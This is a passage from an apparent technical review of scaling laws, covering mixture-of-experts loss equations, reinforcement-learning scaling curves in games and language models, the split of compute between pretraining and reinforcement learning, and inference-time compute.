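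Another explanation is the form of Clark's equation, which makes the benefit of experts fall linearly as log N_act rises, so it must eventually cross zero. In an equation that adds separate size and data terms to a constant minimum loss, the benefit can shrink without ever reversing. The two equations can give similar predictions over the range of the experiments but completely different ones at a trillion parameters.

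### One law for dense and sparse models

Ludziejewski and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Krajewski's, returned to full-sized experts and let their number vary from 1, a dense model, to 32. For any given number of experts X, their law has the dense form:

L = E + A(X)/N_act^a(X) + B(X)/D^b(X)

In the new part of the law, A and B follow power laws in the adjusted number of experts X', and the exponents a and b change in proportion to the logarithm of X'. The law has 11 constants. The team fitted it to more than 280 runs with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, adjusting the learning rate for model size and number of experts. They held out the 30 runs with the lowest loss for testing. The law predicted those losses much more closely than Krajewski and colleagues did, with a typical error of 0.0039 and a largest error of 0.018.

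The published constants allow a comparison of a dense model with an eight-expert model, each trained with 10^21 FLOP divided optimally between model size and data. This budget is about twice the compute of the experiment's largest run. The sparse model's total size comes from the team's rule for counting parameters.

| | Dense | Eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 5.7 billion | 3.8 billion |
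| Total parameters | 5.7 billion | about 21 billion |
| Training tokens | 29 billion | 44 billion |
| Size term | 0.513 | 0.542 |
| Data term | 0.474 | 0.389 |
| Floor | 1.364 | 1.364 |
| Loss | 2.350 | 2.295 |

The sparse model has fewer active parameters, and its size term is slightly worse. Its loss is still lower because using less compute per token lets it train on 50% more text, and because its data term falls faster. A dense model would need about 1.8 times the compute to close the 0.055 gap in loss, which is close to the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for sparse models. With 32 experts, the same calculation gives a factor of 3.1.

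The best split of compute between parameters and training tokens also changes. At 10^20 FLOP, it is about 6 tokens per parameter for a dense model and 37 per active parameter for a model with 32 experts. At 10^22 FLOP, the ratios are about 5 and 11. A developer who used the dense ratio for a sparse model would make the model too large and train it on too few tokens. The dense ratio is itself well below the roughly 20 tokens per parameter implied by the corrected Hoffmann fit, so the best ratio seems to depend on the data and training setup as well as the architecture.

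Sparse models need more memory because the hardware has to hold every expert, but they can still outperform dense models when memory is limited. Among models with 1.1 billion total parameters trained with equal compute, those with two and four experts had a lower loss than the dense one and used 36 and 61 percent less compute per token. This advantage disappears if the compute budget grows and the memory does not. On a chip with 80 gigabytes, the best number of experts under the scaling law falls from at least 32 at 10^21 FLOP to 8 at 10^23, and at 10^24 a dense model is best.

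### Sparsity as a variable

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, replaced the number of experts with sparsity, S, the share of experts that a token does not use. A layer that runs 2 of 16 experts has a sparsity of 0.875. Their law keeps the dense terms and adds two:

L = E + A/N_total^a + B/D^b + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N_total^γ)

Since 1 − S is roughly the active share of the model, the last term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. The team left models with a sparsity of 0.98 out of the fit, then checked the law on them. This tests whether the law extends to sparser models, but not whether it extends to larger budgets.

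If total size is unlimited, the best sparsity approaches 1 at every budget tested. The best model then has more total parameters and fewer active ones, and it trains on more text. If total size is fixed, there is a best sparsity short of 1, because a small model with very few active parameters does too little computation per token. That best value falls as the training budget rises, in line with the memory results of Ludziejewski and colleagues. (One line in the discussion by Abnar and colleagues has it rising, but this conflicts with their plotted results.)

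*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same equation to new runs with a different definition of sparsity. At all five budgets, greater sparsity again raised the best total size, lowered the best active size and reduced the loss. A second experiment rarely confirms a sparse scaling law in this way. Neither result accounts for memory use or data movement between chips, which tend to rise with sparsity.

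A related approach fits the saving directly instead of the loss. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Changxin Tian and colleagues propose a measure called efficiency leverage. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026), this measure combines the effects of the active share and granularity.

### Laws with more variables

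By September 2025 the equations had grown considerably. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, used five variables: total size, active size, data, the number of experts each token uses (K) and the share of those that are shared experts, which process every token (R). Their law is

L = E + A/N_total^a + C/N_act^a + B/D^b + P × Q

where P = eK + f/K + mR² + nR and Q = 1/N_total^a + k/N_act^a + h × N_act/N_total.

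This law gives the clearest evidence that both total and active parameters belong in the equation, since each has its own power-law term, with the same exponent of 0.238. When Zhao and colleagues used only total size and data, as in a dense law, the average error on validation runs was 0.0180. Adding active size reduced it to 0.0125, then adding the number of experts used reduced it to 0.0083, and adding the share of shared experts reduced it to 0.0059. Two earlier MoE laws, refitted to the same data, had errors of 0.0152 and 0.0179. The team trained 446 models, fitted the law on runs with up to 3.4 billion total parameters and 50 billion tokens, and checked it on models of up to 9 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

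The design rules that follow from the law are less secure than its predictions of loss. The factor P is smallest when each token uses about seven experts, whatever the model's size, and a model with a trillion parameters reaches its lowest loss with about 20 percent of them active. When the law also accounts for cost, the recommended share falls to between 5 and 9 percent for typical models. Developers have departed well away from both recommendations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates about 3 percent of its parameters, and Kimi K3 uses 18 experts per token. These choices don't prove the law wrong, because developers also weigh the cost of serving users and have changed other parts of their models. But the largest model used to fit the law has less than a hundredth as many parameters as either of these models.

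Wan and colleagues object to this growth in the number of constants. Hoffmann and colleagues used over 400 models to fit five constants, about 80 per constant, while Zhao and colleagues used 268 to fit 12, about 22 per constant. Wan's team trained more than 670 sparse models at six budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, searched for the best design at each budget, and fitted power laws to those designs instead of adding variables to the loss equation. The best amount of computation per token grew as the 0.54 power of the budget and the best amount of text as the 0.46 power, not far from the roughly equal powers for dense transformers.

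Their most useful finding for forecasters is that the exact design matters less at larger scale. As budgets grew, a wider range of model widths came within 0.1 percent of the lowest loss. A poor choice of shape therefore distorts small experiments most easily, and every scaling law depends on small experiments. The team fixed the routing at 8 of 288 experts and cautions against extrapolating beyond its six budgets.

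### Exponents for size, data and compute

The form of the dense scaling law held up well in sparse models. With the number of experts fixed, loss still follows a floor plus one power law in model size and another in data. Ludziejewski and colleagues tested this by fitting a separate dense-style equation for each number of experts. The typical error on held-out runs was 0.0041, almost the same as for the joint law.

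The exponents did change. The last column of this table combines the other two into the compute exponent, ab/(a + b).

| Experts | Size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.098 |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.098 |

As the number of experts rises, loss falls more slowly with active size and faster with data, and the two changes nearly cancel. The constants fitted by Krajewski and colleagues show the same pattern, although they count total parameters. From dense to sparse models, their size exponent falls from 0.126 to 0.115, their data exponent rises from 0.127 to 0.147, and the compute exponent changes only from 0.063 to 0.065. A forecaster who knew only the dense slope of loss against compute would have been nearly right about the sparse slope, but would have misjudged the loss at a given amount of compute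 and the best way to split compute between model size and data.

This conclusion holds within each experiment, but not when numbers from different experiments are mixed. The size exponent for dense transformers alone is 0.126 with an estimated floor of 0.47 in one of these studies, 0.182 with a floor of 1.36 in the other, and 0.348 with a floor of 1.82 in the corrected Hoffmann fit. A lower floor leaves more of the loss to be fitted by the power laws, which makes them shallower, so combining an exponent from one paper with constants from another would produce a meaningless forecast. The exponent varies even within one team's work. A smaller set of runs by Krajewski and colleagues, with 16 times the feedforward parameters instead of 64, gives a compute exponent of 0.072.

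### Disagreement over whether the advantage grows

The studies appear to disagree about how the benefit of sparsity changes with scale. The benefit of experts shrinks as model size increases in Clark's law but grows with compute in Krajewski's. Abnar and colleagues found no significant change in the slope of loss against sparsity as compute increased.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the advantage is measured in loss or in compute. Under the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the reduction in loss from using eight experts shrinks from 0.060 at 10^20 FLOP to 0.055 at 10^21 and 0.050 at 10^22, but the compute-equivalent gain rises from 1.7 to 1.8 to 2.0. This happens because the loss curve flattens as compute grows, so each further reduction in loss takes more compute. For the same reason, the steady effect on loss that Abnar and colleagues found would amount to a growing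 saving in compute.

The advantage of sparse models also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. It shrinks if the number of active parameters grows but the amount of training text does not, or if compute grows but memory does not. It grows if all of these can increase together, which is closest to how a large developer plans a new model.

The size of the gain is still disputed. At 10^20 FLOP, Krajewski and colleagues estimate a 20-fold gain, while the joint law gives 2.9-fold for 32 experts. At 10^25 FLOP, the estimates are more than 40-fold and about 4.5-fold. The larger estimates assume 64 times the feedforward parameters and finely divided experts, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A shallow loss curve also inflates any gain measured in compute. Cutting the reducible loss by 17 percent is equivalent to a 19-fold increase in compute if the curve's exponent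 is 0.063, but only a 7-fold increase if it is 0.094.

The smaller figures are preferable for two further reasons. The largest run by Krajewski and colleagues used about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, so the 20-fold claim compares a sparse model that would need several times that compute with a dense one that would need more than 100 times as much. They also used the same peak learning rate, 0.0002, for every model. The rule that Ludziejewski and colleagues later fitted would give a dense model with 25 million parameters a rate about 22 times higher, and a sparse one with 64 experts a rate about 8 times higher. These factors are only rough, because the two setups differ in batch size and data and the rule was not fitted to 64 experts, but they suggest that the fixed rate held the dense models back more.

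For forecasting, how fast the gain from sparsity grows with compute matters more than how large it is. Under the joint law, each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by only 8 or 9 percent. In the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, the same increase multiplied the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers by 2.4. Treating the gain from sparsity as constant across scales therefore introduces only a small error.

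### A theory with dense exponents

Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derived scaling exponents for sparse models from mathematical assumptions instead of fitting them. The theory assumes that the data, although it has many coordinates, really varies in only d independent directions, and that the function to be learned has smoothness s. A model trained on n examples then has an expected error of at most roughly

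N_act^(−2s/d) + N_act/n + R/n

The first term is the error from the model's limited size. The second grows with the number of active parameters that must be estimated from the examples. The third accounts for routing through R, which grows only logarithmically with the number of experts. Setting the first two terms equal gives the best active size for n examples, and the error then falls as n to the power −2s/(2s + d).

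These are the same exponents the theory gives for dense transformers, with active parameters in place of total parameters. The theory therefore predicts that adding experts changes the constant but not the rate. In the experiments, the compute exponent barely changed, as predicted, but the data exponent rose from 0.197 with 1 expert to 0.265 with 32.

That mismatch is compatible with the theory, which sets an upper limit on the error, so real training may do better. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes any faster improvement to things the proof leaves out, such as experts that specialise. The proof also uses squared error, whereas language models use the logarithm of a probability, and it assumes that training finds the best possible fit to the examples. The proof gives a reason to expect dense exponents as a baseline, but researchers still have to measure how far sparse models depart from them.

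### Equal loss and equal skill

These laws all predict loss, but forecasters usually want to know what a model can do. For dense models, lower loss has predicted better test results fairly well. Sparse models might have different skills from dense models with the same loss if they reach it by storing more knowledge and computing less per token.

Abnar and colleagues plotted test error against pretraining loss for models of different sparsity. The models saw a few worked examples before each question. On tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, the points fell along one line, so sparsity made no difference among models with the same loss. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss.

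Abnar and colleagues tentatively suggest that such questions depend more on processing the passage than on stored facts, and that a sparse model has less computation per token for this processing. A further experiment gives some support: when the models wrote out intermediate steps before answering, which adds computation, the sparse ones gained more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. The team cautions that the gap might fade at larger compute budgets, where the best models have more active parameters.

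*Mixture of Parrots* (2024), by Samy Jelassi and colleagues, gives similar evidence. According to Abnar's summary, adding experts kept improving performance on memorisation tasks, but on complex reasoning sparse models levelled off and fell behind dense ones. However, the comparison matched models by total parameters, not by loss. A sparse model does far less computation per token than a dense model of the same total size, so it might lag on reasoning because it is weaker overall. Testing whether loss has become a worse guide to task performance requires comparing models at equal loss.

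The evidence comparing sparse and dense models at equal loss comes mainly from one team and from models far smaller than those now in use. Wan and colleagues compared several hundred sparse designs by loss alone, and they consider it unresolved whether the designs with the lowest loss also perform best on downstream tasks. A forecaster can probably apply the relation between loss and test scores in dense models to sparse models on knowledge tasks, but would risk overrating sparse models on tasks that require working through a text.

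## Scaling experiments with reinforcement learning

Sparse models made it harder to define a model's size, but researchers could still compare them by their loss on ordinary text. Reinforcement learning has no such common measure. OpenAI showed in 2024 that o1's accuracy rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, but it published no equation for others to test. The first large study of this relationship came thirteen months later. By then, researchers who trained programs to play games had been working on the same problem for several years.

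### Why the pretraining law did not carry over

Developers train a reasoning model on problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and have it attempt each one several times. A checker rewards correct final answers, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. When all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

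In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so the data change as it improves, whereas pretraining text stays the same whatever the model has already learned. A weak model rarely reaches a correct answer and so has little to learn from. Once it is strong, it solves many of its problems every time and learns nothing more from them.

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, analyze a simple case where a model makes a series of T decisions and is rewarded only if all are right. If each decision is right with probability P, the model earns a reward on a fraction P^T of its attempts. With six decisions, that fraction is 5 percent when P is 0.6 and 53 percent when P is 0.9, so learning is slow at first and then speeds up. The pretraining power law has no slow start, because each tenfold increase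 in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

The performance measure on the left side of the equation is also a problem. A pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and a game score depends on how many points the designers happened to award for each achievement.

Compute is harder to count in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. The formula 6 × N × D estimates the compute needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate attempts and score them. Two runs with the same total compute can divide it very differently among training, generation, and scoring.

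### Measures of skill in games

Two-player games avoid the problem of arbitrary scores because players can be compared by who wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play the board game Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. Jones rated the models by Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

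Within each training run, Elo followed a roughly S-shaped curve. On the rising part of the curve, the best models gained about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the curves for larger ones. Another program could already play Hex perfectly on these boards, so Jones also knew the top of each curve. Nobody knows the equivalent level for a language model solving mathematics problems.

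Many tasks have no opponent. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a player earns one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. Reaching an average of 5 or 10 points takes some skill in aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more, so the average score climbs unevenly. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by using compute itself as the score. They defined an agent's intrinsic performance, I, as the least compute with which any model in the same family can reach the same average score. With this measure, a familiar equation fitted their results in several games and in a simple image-labelling task:

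I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α + (E_c/E)^γ

N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are fitted constants. This is essentially Kaplan's law for language models, with interactions in place of tokens and I^(−β) in place of loss.

The power law reappeared under the new measure, but it was less useful. Intrinsic performance equals compute by definition for the best models at each budget, so the equation can help a developer choose a model size but cannot forecast how many enemies an agent from a larger training run will destroy.

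The best model size grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between 0.40 and 0.65 in the group of games that includes StarPilot and 0.76 in the strategy game Dota 2, compared with about 0.50 for language models. Hilton and colleagues consider their measurements too imprecise to rule out that the exponent is 0.50 in every case. The constants clearly changed, since the best model for a given amount of compute was smaller in all the games than in language modelling, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

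In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) returned to StarPilot and measured agents by Elo rating, which can forecast performance. They turned the single-player game into a tournament. Each pair of agents plays the same 1,024 game instances separately, and the higher score wins each instance. The win rates determine each agent's Elo rating. The team did the same for Craftax, a game of exploration and combat.

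Zheng and colleagues fitted straight lines of Elo against the logarithm of compute for two games, StarPilot and Craftax, using budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, the predictions were wrong by about 6 percentage points of win rate in both games. At 10^19 FLOP, a hundred times the largest budget in the fit, they were too high by about 11 percentage points, or 80 Elo points, which is roughly the gain the lines predict from doubling compute. Lines fitted to average score instead of Elo did much worse. In StarPilot, the line fitted the smaller runs well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the smaller runs.

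The best model size grew as the 0.44 power of compute in StarPilot and the 0.43 power in Craftax, close to the exponent for language models. Elo ranks an agent only against the other agents in the tournament, so a forecaster cannot tell from a predicted rating what the agent will be able to do.

Craftax also produced an exception to the rule that larger budgets favour larger models. The larger of two models was ahead at 10^14 FLOP, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the rules of the game. Agents first learn to fight enemies and later to enter a dungeon, which earns more reward. Entering the dungeon on the first level does not require fighting, so agents stop fighting as they learn to enter it. Models can then reuse the capacity they had devoted to fighting instead of needing more, which favours the smaller model because it gets more practice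 for the same compute.

The team argues from this result that scaling laws need not exist for arbitrary environments. One reward can suppress learning from another, and whether this happens depends on both the environment and the algorithm. The evidence is a single reversal in one game with one algorithm, and the overall Elo trend still held. But it shows that a smooth trend over several orders of magnitude can contain a range where the usual advice on model size is wrong.

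### A sigmoid for language models

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to look for a predictable scaling curve in language models trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the runs trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated attempts and the other 16 updated the model.

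Every 100 updates, the team measured the average pass rate on 1,000 problems that it had kept out of training. The equation it fitted to these measurements is

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, so a smaller Cmid means faster progress. B sets how steeply the curve climbs. All these values are for one model trained on one set of problems.

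The equation is closer to the pretraining law than it looks. Rearranging it gives

(R − R0)/(A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B

The ratio of the gain made so far to the gain still to come is a power of compute. A straight line in Elo is similar, since it makes the odds of winning a power of compute. When C is much larger than Cmid, the remaining gain shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−B), as reducible loss does. But the ceiling A can change with a detail of the training algorithm, whereas the floor in a pretraining law was about the same for LSTMs and transformers trained on the same data.

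The upper part of the sigmoid is almost a power law, so the team also tried fitting a power law with a ceiling, A − D/C^B, to its longest run, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off near a pass rate of 0.65. When fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead changed the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to data from late in the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, which is too late for a useful forecast.

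Khatri and colleagues leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems, out of their fits because during that period the pass rate rises almost in a straight line and unstable recipes behave erratically. This choice made little difference for the longest run, where a fit to all the data from 0 to 100,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.655.

### When a straight line looks right

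Many researchers use a simpler, log-linear equation, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. It can easily be mistaken for the correct equation. For example, if R0 is 0.20, A is 0.60 and B is 1, the sigmoid gives a pass rate of 0.40 at Cmid and 0.564 at ten times Cmid. A log-linear line that rises by 0.164 for each tenfold increase passes through both points.

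| Compute as a multiple of Cmid | Sigmoid | Log-linear line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.581 | 0.613 |
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.727 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.891 |

The sigmoid is symmetrical around its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, so the line also passes exactly through it at a tenth of Cmid. Between 0.1 and 10 times Cmid, the two differ by at most about 0.022, which noise in the measurements could easily hide. A developer who had increased compute a hundredfold across that range and seen steady gains throughout would have no obvious reason to expect them to stop.

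If compute is doubled beyond that range, the two predictions differ by only 0.03. At a hundred times Cmid, the line predicts 0.73, while the sigmoid predicts just under 0.60. At about 4,600 times Cmid, the line's prediction exceeds 1, which is meaningless. A successful forecast at twice the compute is therefore weak evidence for either equation at ten times the compute.

### Changes that raised the ceiling

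Khatri and colleagues found that recipes differed in their ceilings, so developers can't choose one by speed alone. One of the largest effects came from using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to this mismatch, and the added precision reduces it.

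The loss function also affected the ceiling, particularly through how it limits the influence of tokens whose probability has changed since the model generated them. Replacing DAPO, a widely used loss function, with either of two alternatives raised the ceiling substantially. Changing the limit within DAPO also moved the ceiling.

Other choices, such as how the algorithm averages over attempts, how it rescales rewards, and whether it penalises long answers, mainly changed the speed. Letting the chips generate attempts without stopping for each update increased the speed a lot and the ceiling only slightly, if at all. Part of the speed gain comes from less idle time, so a curve measured in GPU-hours can improve because of better scheduling, with no change in what the model learns from each attempt.

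The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Almost all the ceilings now agreed within the 0.02 margin of error, and the runs differed mostly in speed. Even the precision fix no longer mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model, although it helped again in a larger sparse one. A ceiling is therefore a property of the whole recipe, and some apparent limits of reinforcement learning may be flaws that another part of the recipe can compensate for.

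Changes to the size of the experiment did raise ScaleRL's ceiling:

| Run | A | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Sparse model with 17 billion active parameters | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches both slow early progress. With the fitted values, the standard run has made 93 percent of its eventual gain after 10,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer answers has made only 44 percent. A team that compared the two at that point would choose the one with the lower ceiling. The same mistake is possible when the power laws of two architectures cross. The sparse model had the highest ceiling of all and overtook the dense model's performance with a sixth of the dense model's reinforcement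 learning compute.

### How far the curves predict

Khatri and colleagues tested the sigmoid by fitting it to the first part of a run and comparing its predictions with the rest. They extrapolated from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours in many runs, from 50,000 to 100,000 in the longest run, and from 16,000 to 45,000 with the sparse model. The predictions matched closely each time. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within 0.015 of their typical value.

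These are good results, but the published parameters show that the runs had already made most of their fitted gains when the predictions began. The standard recipe had made about 90 percent of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, the longest run 93 percent by 50,000, and the sparse model 90 percent by 16,000. In the longest run, the second 50,000 GPU-hours raised the fitted pass rate by at most 0.03. The tests support the sigmoid close to its plateau, where the plain power law fails. They don't show whether anyone could have predicted the plateau from the first half of the gain.

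The forecasts are also narrower than those from pretraining laws, which use small models to predict a large one. Khatri and colleagues fit the sigmoid to the early part of a run to predict the rest of that run. A larger model needs a new fit, and they leave a law that covers model size, pretraining and data to future work.

Sigmoid fits also require stable training. When more than about 10 to 15 percent of a model's answers grow long enough to hit the length limit, training tends to break down and the pass rate falls. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also fits sigmoids to most runs, but for unstable ones it takes the best pass rate reached as the ceiling.

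A year after the ScaleRL study, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) compared the sigmoid with the log-linear equation. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on those problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both equations to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, which brought the total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200.

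Up to update 200, the two equations were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run with only mathematics followed the log-linear prediction more closely, while the run with added programming problems levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. A forecaster could not have told from the quality of the early fits which equation to trust. Both equations predicted results reliably for mathematics tests and for the average over all tests, but less reliably for programming and planning.

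Average results were more regular than results on single tests. *EdgeBench* (2026) also reports this for AI agents that learn while working on a task for hours. A sigmoid fits their average performance across 134 tasks far better than their performance on individual tasks.

The fitted ceilings are less reliable than the short-range predictions, and as estimates of the model's limits they are mostly noise. On MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, the ceiling for the mathematics run was 1.0, the highest value the fit allowed. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, Cheng and colleagues got a ceiling of 0.485 for the mixed run when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they counted updates, although the scores were the same.

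Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both equations fit. In their simplified model, a language model first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards strategies that work. Both the sigmoid and the log-linear equation approximate the resulting curve over a limited range, and which comes closer depends on the conditions. The error grows as the range widens. If this is right, a good fit in one range does not justify using either equation far outside it.

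Khatri and colleagues measured progress on the same kind of problems as those used in training. Cheng and colleagues also measured unrelated skills, which did not improve reliably. Qwen's score on a test of using software tools fell from 30.9 to 22.7 percent after training on mathematics, while the score of Google's Gemma 3 rose from 43.3 to 52.6 percent after training on the same problems. A curve can therefore be accurate for one skill and still poorly predict how the model performs overall.

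### Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Compute used for reinforcement learning is not available for pretraining, and developers must choose how to divide it between the two. Testing every split with large language models would be too expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, then trained them on examples of writing out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding the model only if every move was correct. This last stage covered four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

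Their equation joins the two stages:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute, and f(L) is the pass rate at that amount. The function g gives the increase in pass rate for each tenfold increase in C_RL.

Under this law, a lower pretraining loss predicts a higher pass rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning. At the highest amounts, the rank correlation between loss and pass rate was 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss therefore still predicted performance, even though reinforcement learning does not aim to reduce it.

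Shen and colleagues chose a log-linear equation because most of their runs stopped well before levelling off, so they could not determine the ceiling of a sigmoid. Only the runs with the smallest model were long enough to fit a sigmoid, and in those runs the ceiling could also be predicted from pretraining loss.

The team then combined the joint law with a pretraining law of the kind Hoffmann and colleagues use, to search for the best division of budgets up to 10^21 FLOP. As the budget grew and the best model size rose from 50 million to 680 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent to 28 percent. The best ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters did not depart systematically from the usual compute-optimal rule. So in this experiment the old rule for dividing pretraining compute survived, and developers needed a new rule only for dividing compute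 between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For comparison, Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute.

The chess percentages may not hold for language models. The largest pretraining budget in the experiment was 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. The log-linear equation also assumes that gains from reinforcement learning never level off. If they do, the last part of the compute assigned to reinforcement learning would help less than predicted, and its best share would be smaller. Shen and colleagues did find the same two effects of pretraining in a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematical text, by comparing 14 versions pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. They used only one model size,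 so they could not test how the results change with the number of parameters.

In the theoretical model by Patel and colleagues, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning can rise over some ranges of the total budget and fall over others, which casts doubt on the idea that it keeps rising. The share also depends on the quality of the worked examples used between pretraining and reinforcement learning, since errors in them make reinforcement learning more valuable. The model assumes that pretraining learns which features of the data matter and that these features then stay fixed, so later training can use them better but cannot repair what pretraining missed. Real reinforcement learning can change a model's features, so the best share may behave differently in practice, but the chess experiment covered too small a range of budgets to rule out a fall at larger ones.

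The best division between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on how success is measured. Shen and colleagues measured both the usual pass rate and pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the pass rate, but in the larger models it barely changed pass@16, which more pretraining often improved more.

Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's pass rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 16 to 33 percent, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 90 to 83 percent. Both measures rose on a planning task that the original model rarely solved. A developer who can check many answers and keep a correct one may therefore want a different balance between the two measures from one who needs the first answer to be right.

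Researchers must also choose between trying more problems and making more attempts at each. When Khatri and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 with the batch size fixed, the curves hardly changed. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises along a sigmoid as more compute is available for generating them. When that study fixed the batch size, however, the pattern became irregular on hard problems, and using more problems sometimes worked better than making more attempts at each.

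## Experiments with compute spent at inference time

A developer pays for pretraining and reinforcement learning once, however many people later use the model. Inference compute adds to the cost of every task, as Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. Since 2021, researchers have measured how much performance improves with inference compute. Some of the curves are nearly as smooth as those for training, but their exponents depend on the benchmark, the method and the model's earlier training.

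### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to spend more compute at inference time is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. All the extra compute goes into one attempt, so if the model misinterprets the problem at the start, it has to detect the mistake itself. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from sampling and search. In sampling, the model writes many complete answers independently, and the system picks one by running a checker such as a set of software tests, taking the most common answer, or having a second model score them all.

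Search methods score unfinished answers and continue only the promising ones. In beam search with 16 candidates and a width of 4, for example, the model writes 16 first steps, a scoring model picks the best 4, and the model writes 4 continuations of each, making 16 again.

A team of agents divides work among several copies of a model that run in parallel and exchange results. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) lists the number of agents and the length of reasoning among the kinds of inference compute a model can be trained to use.

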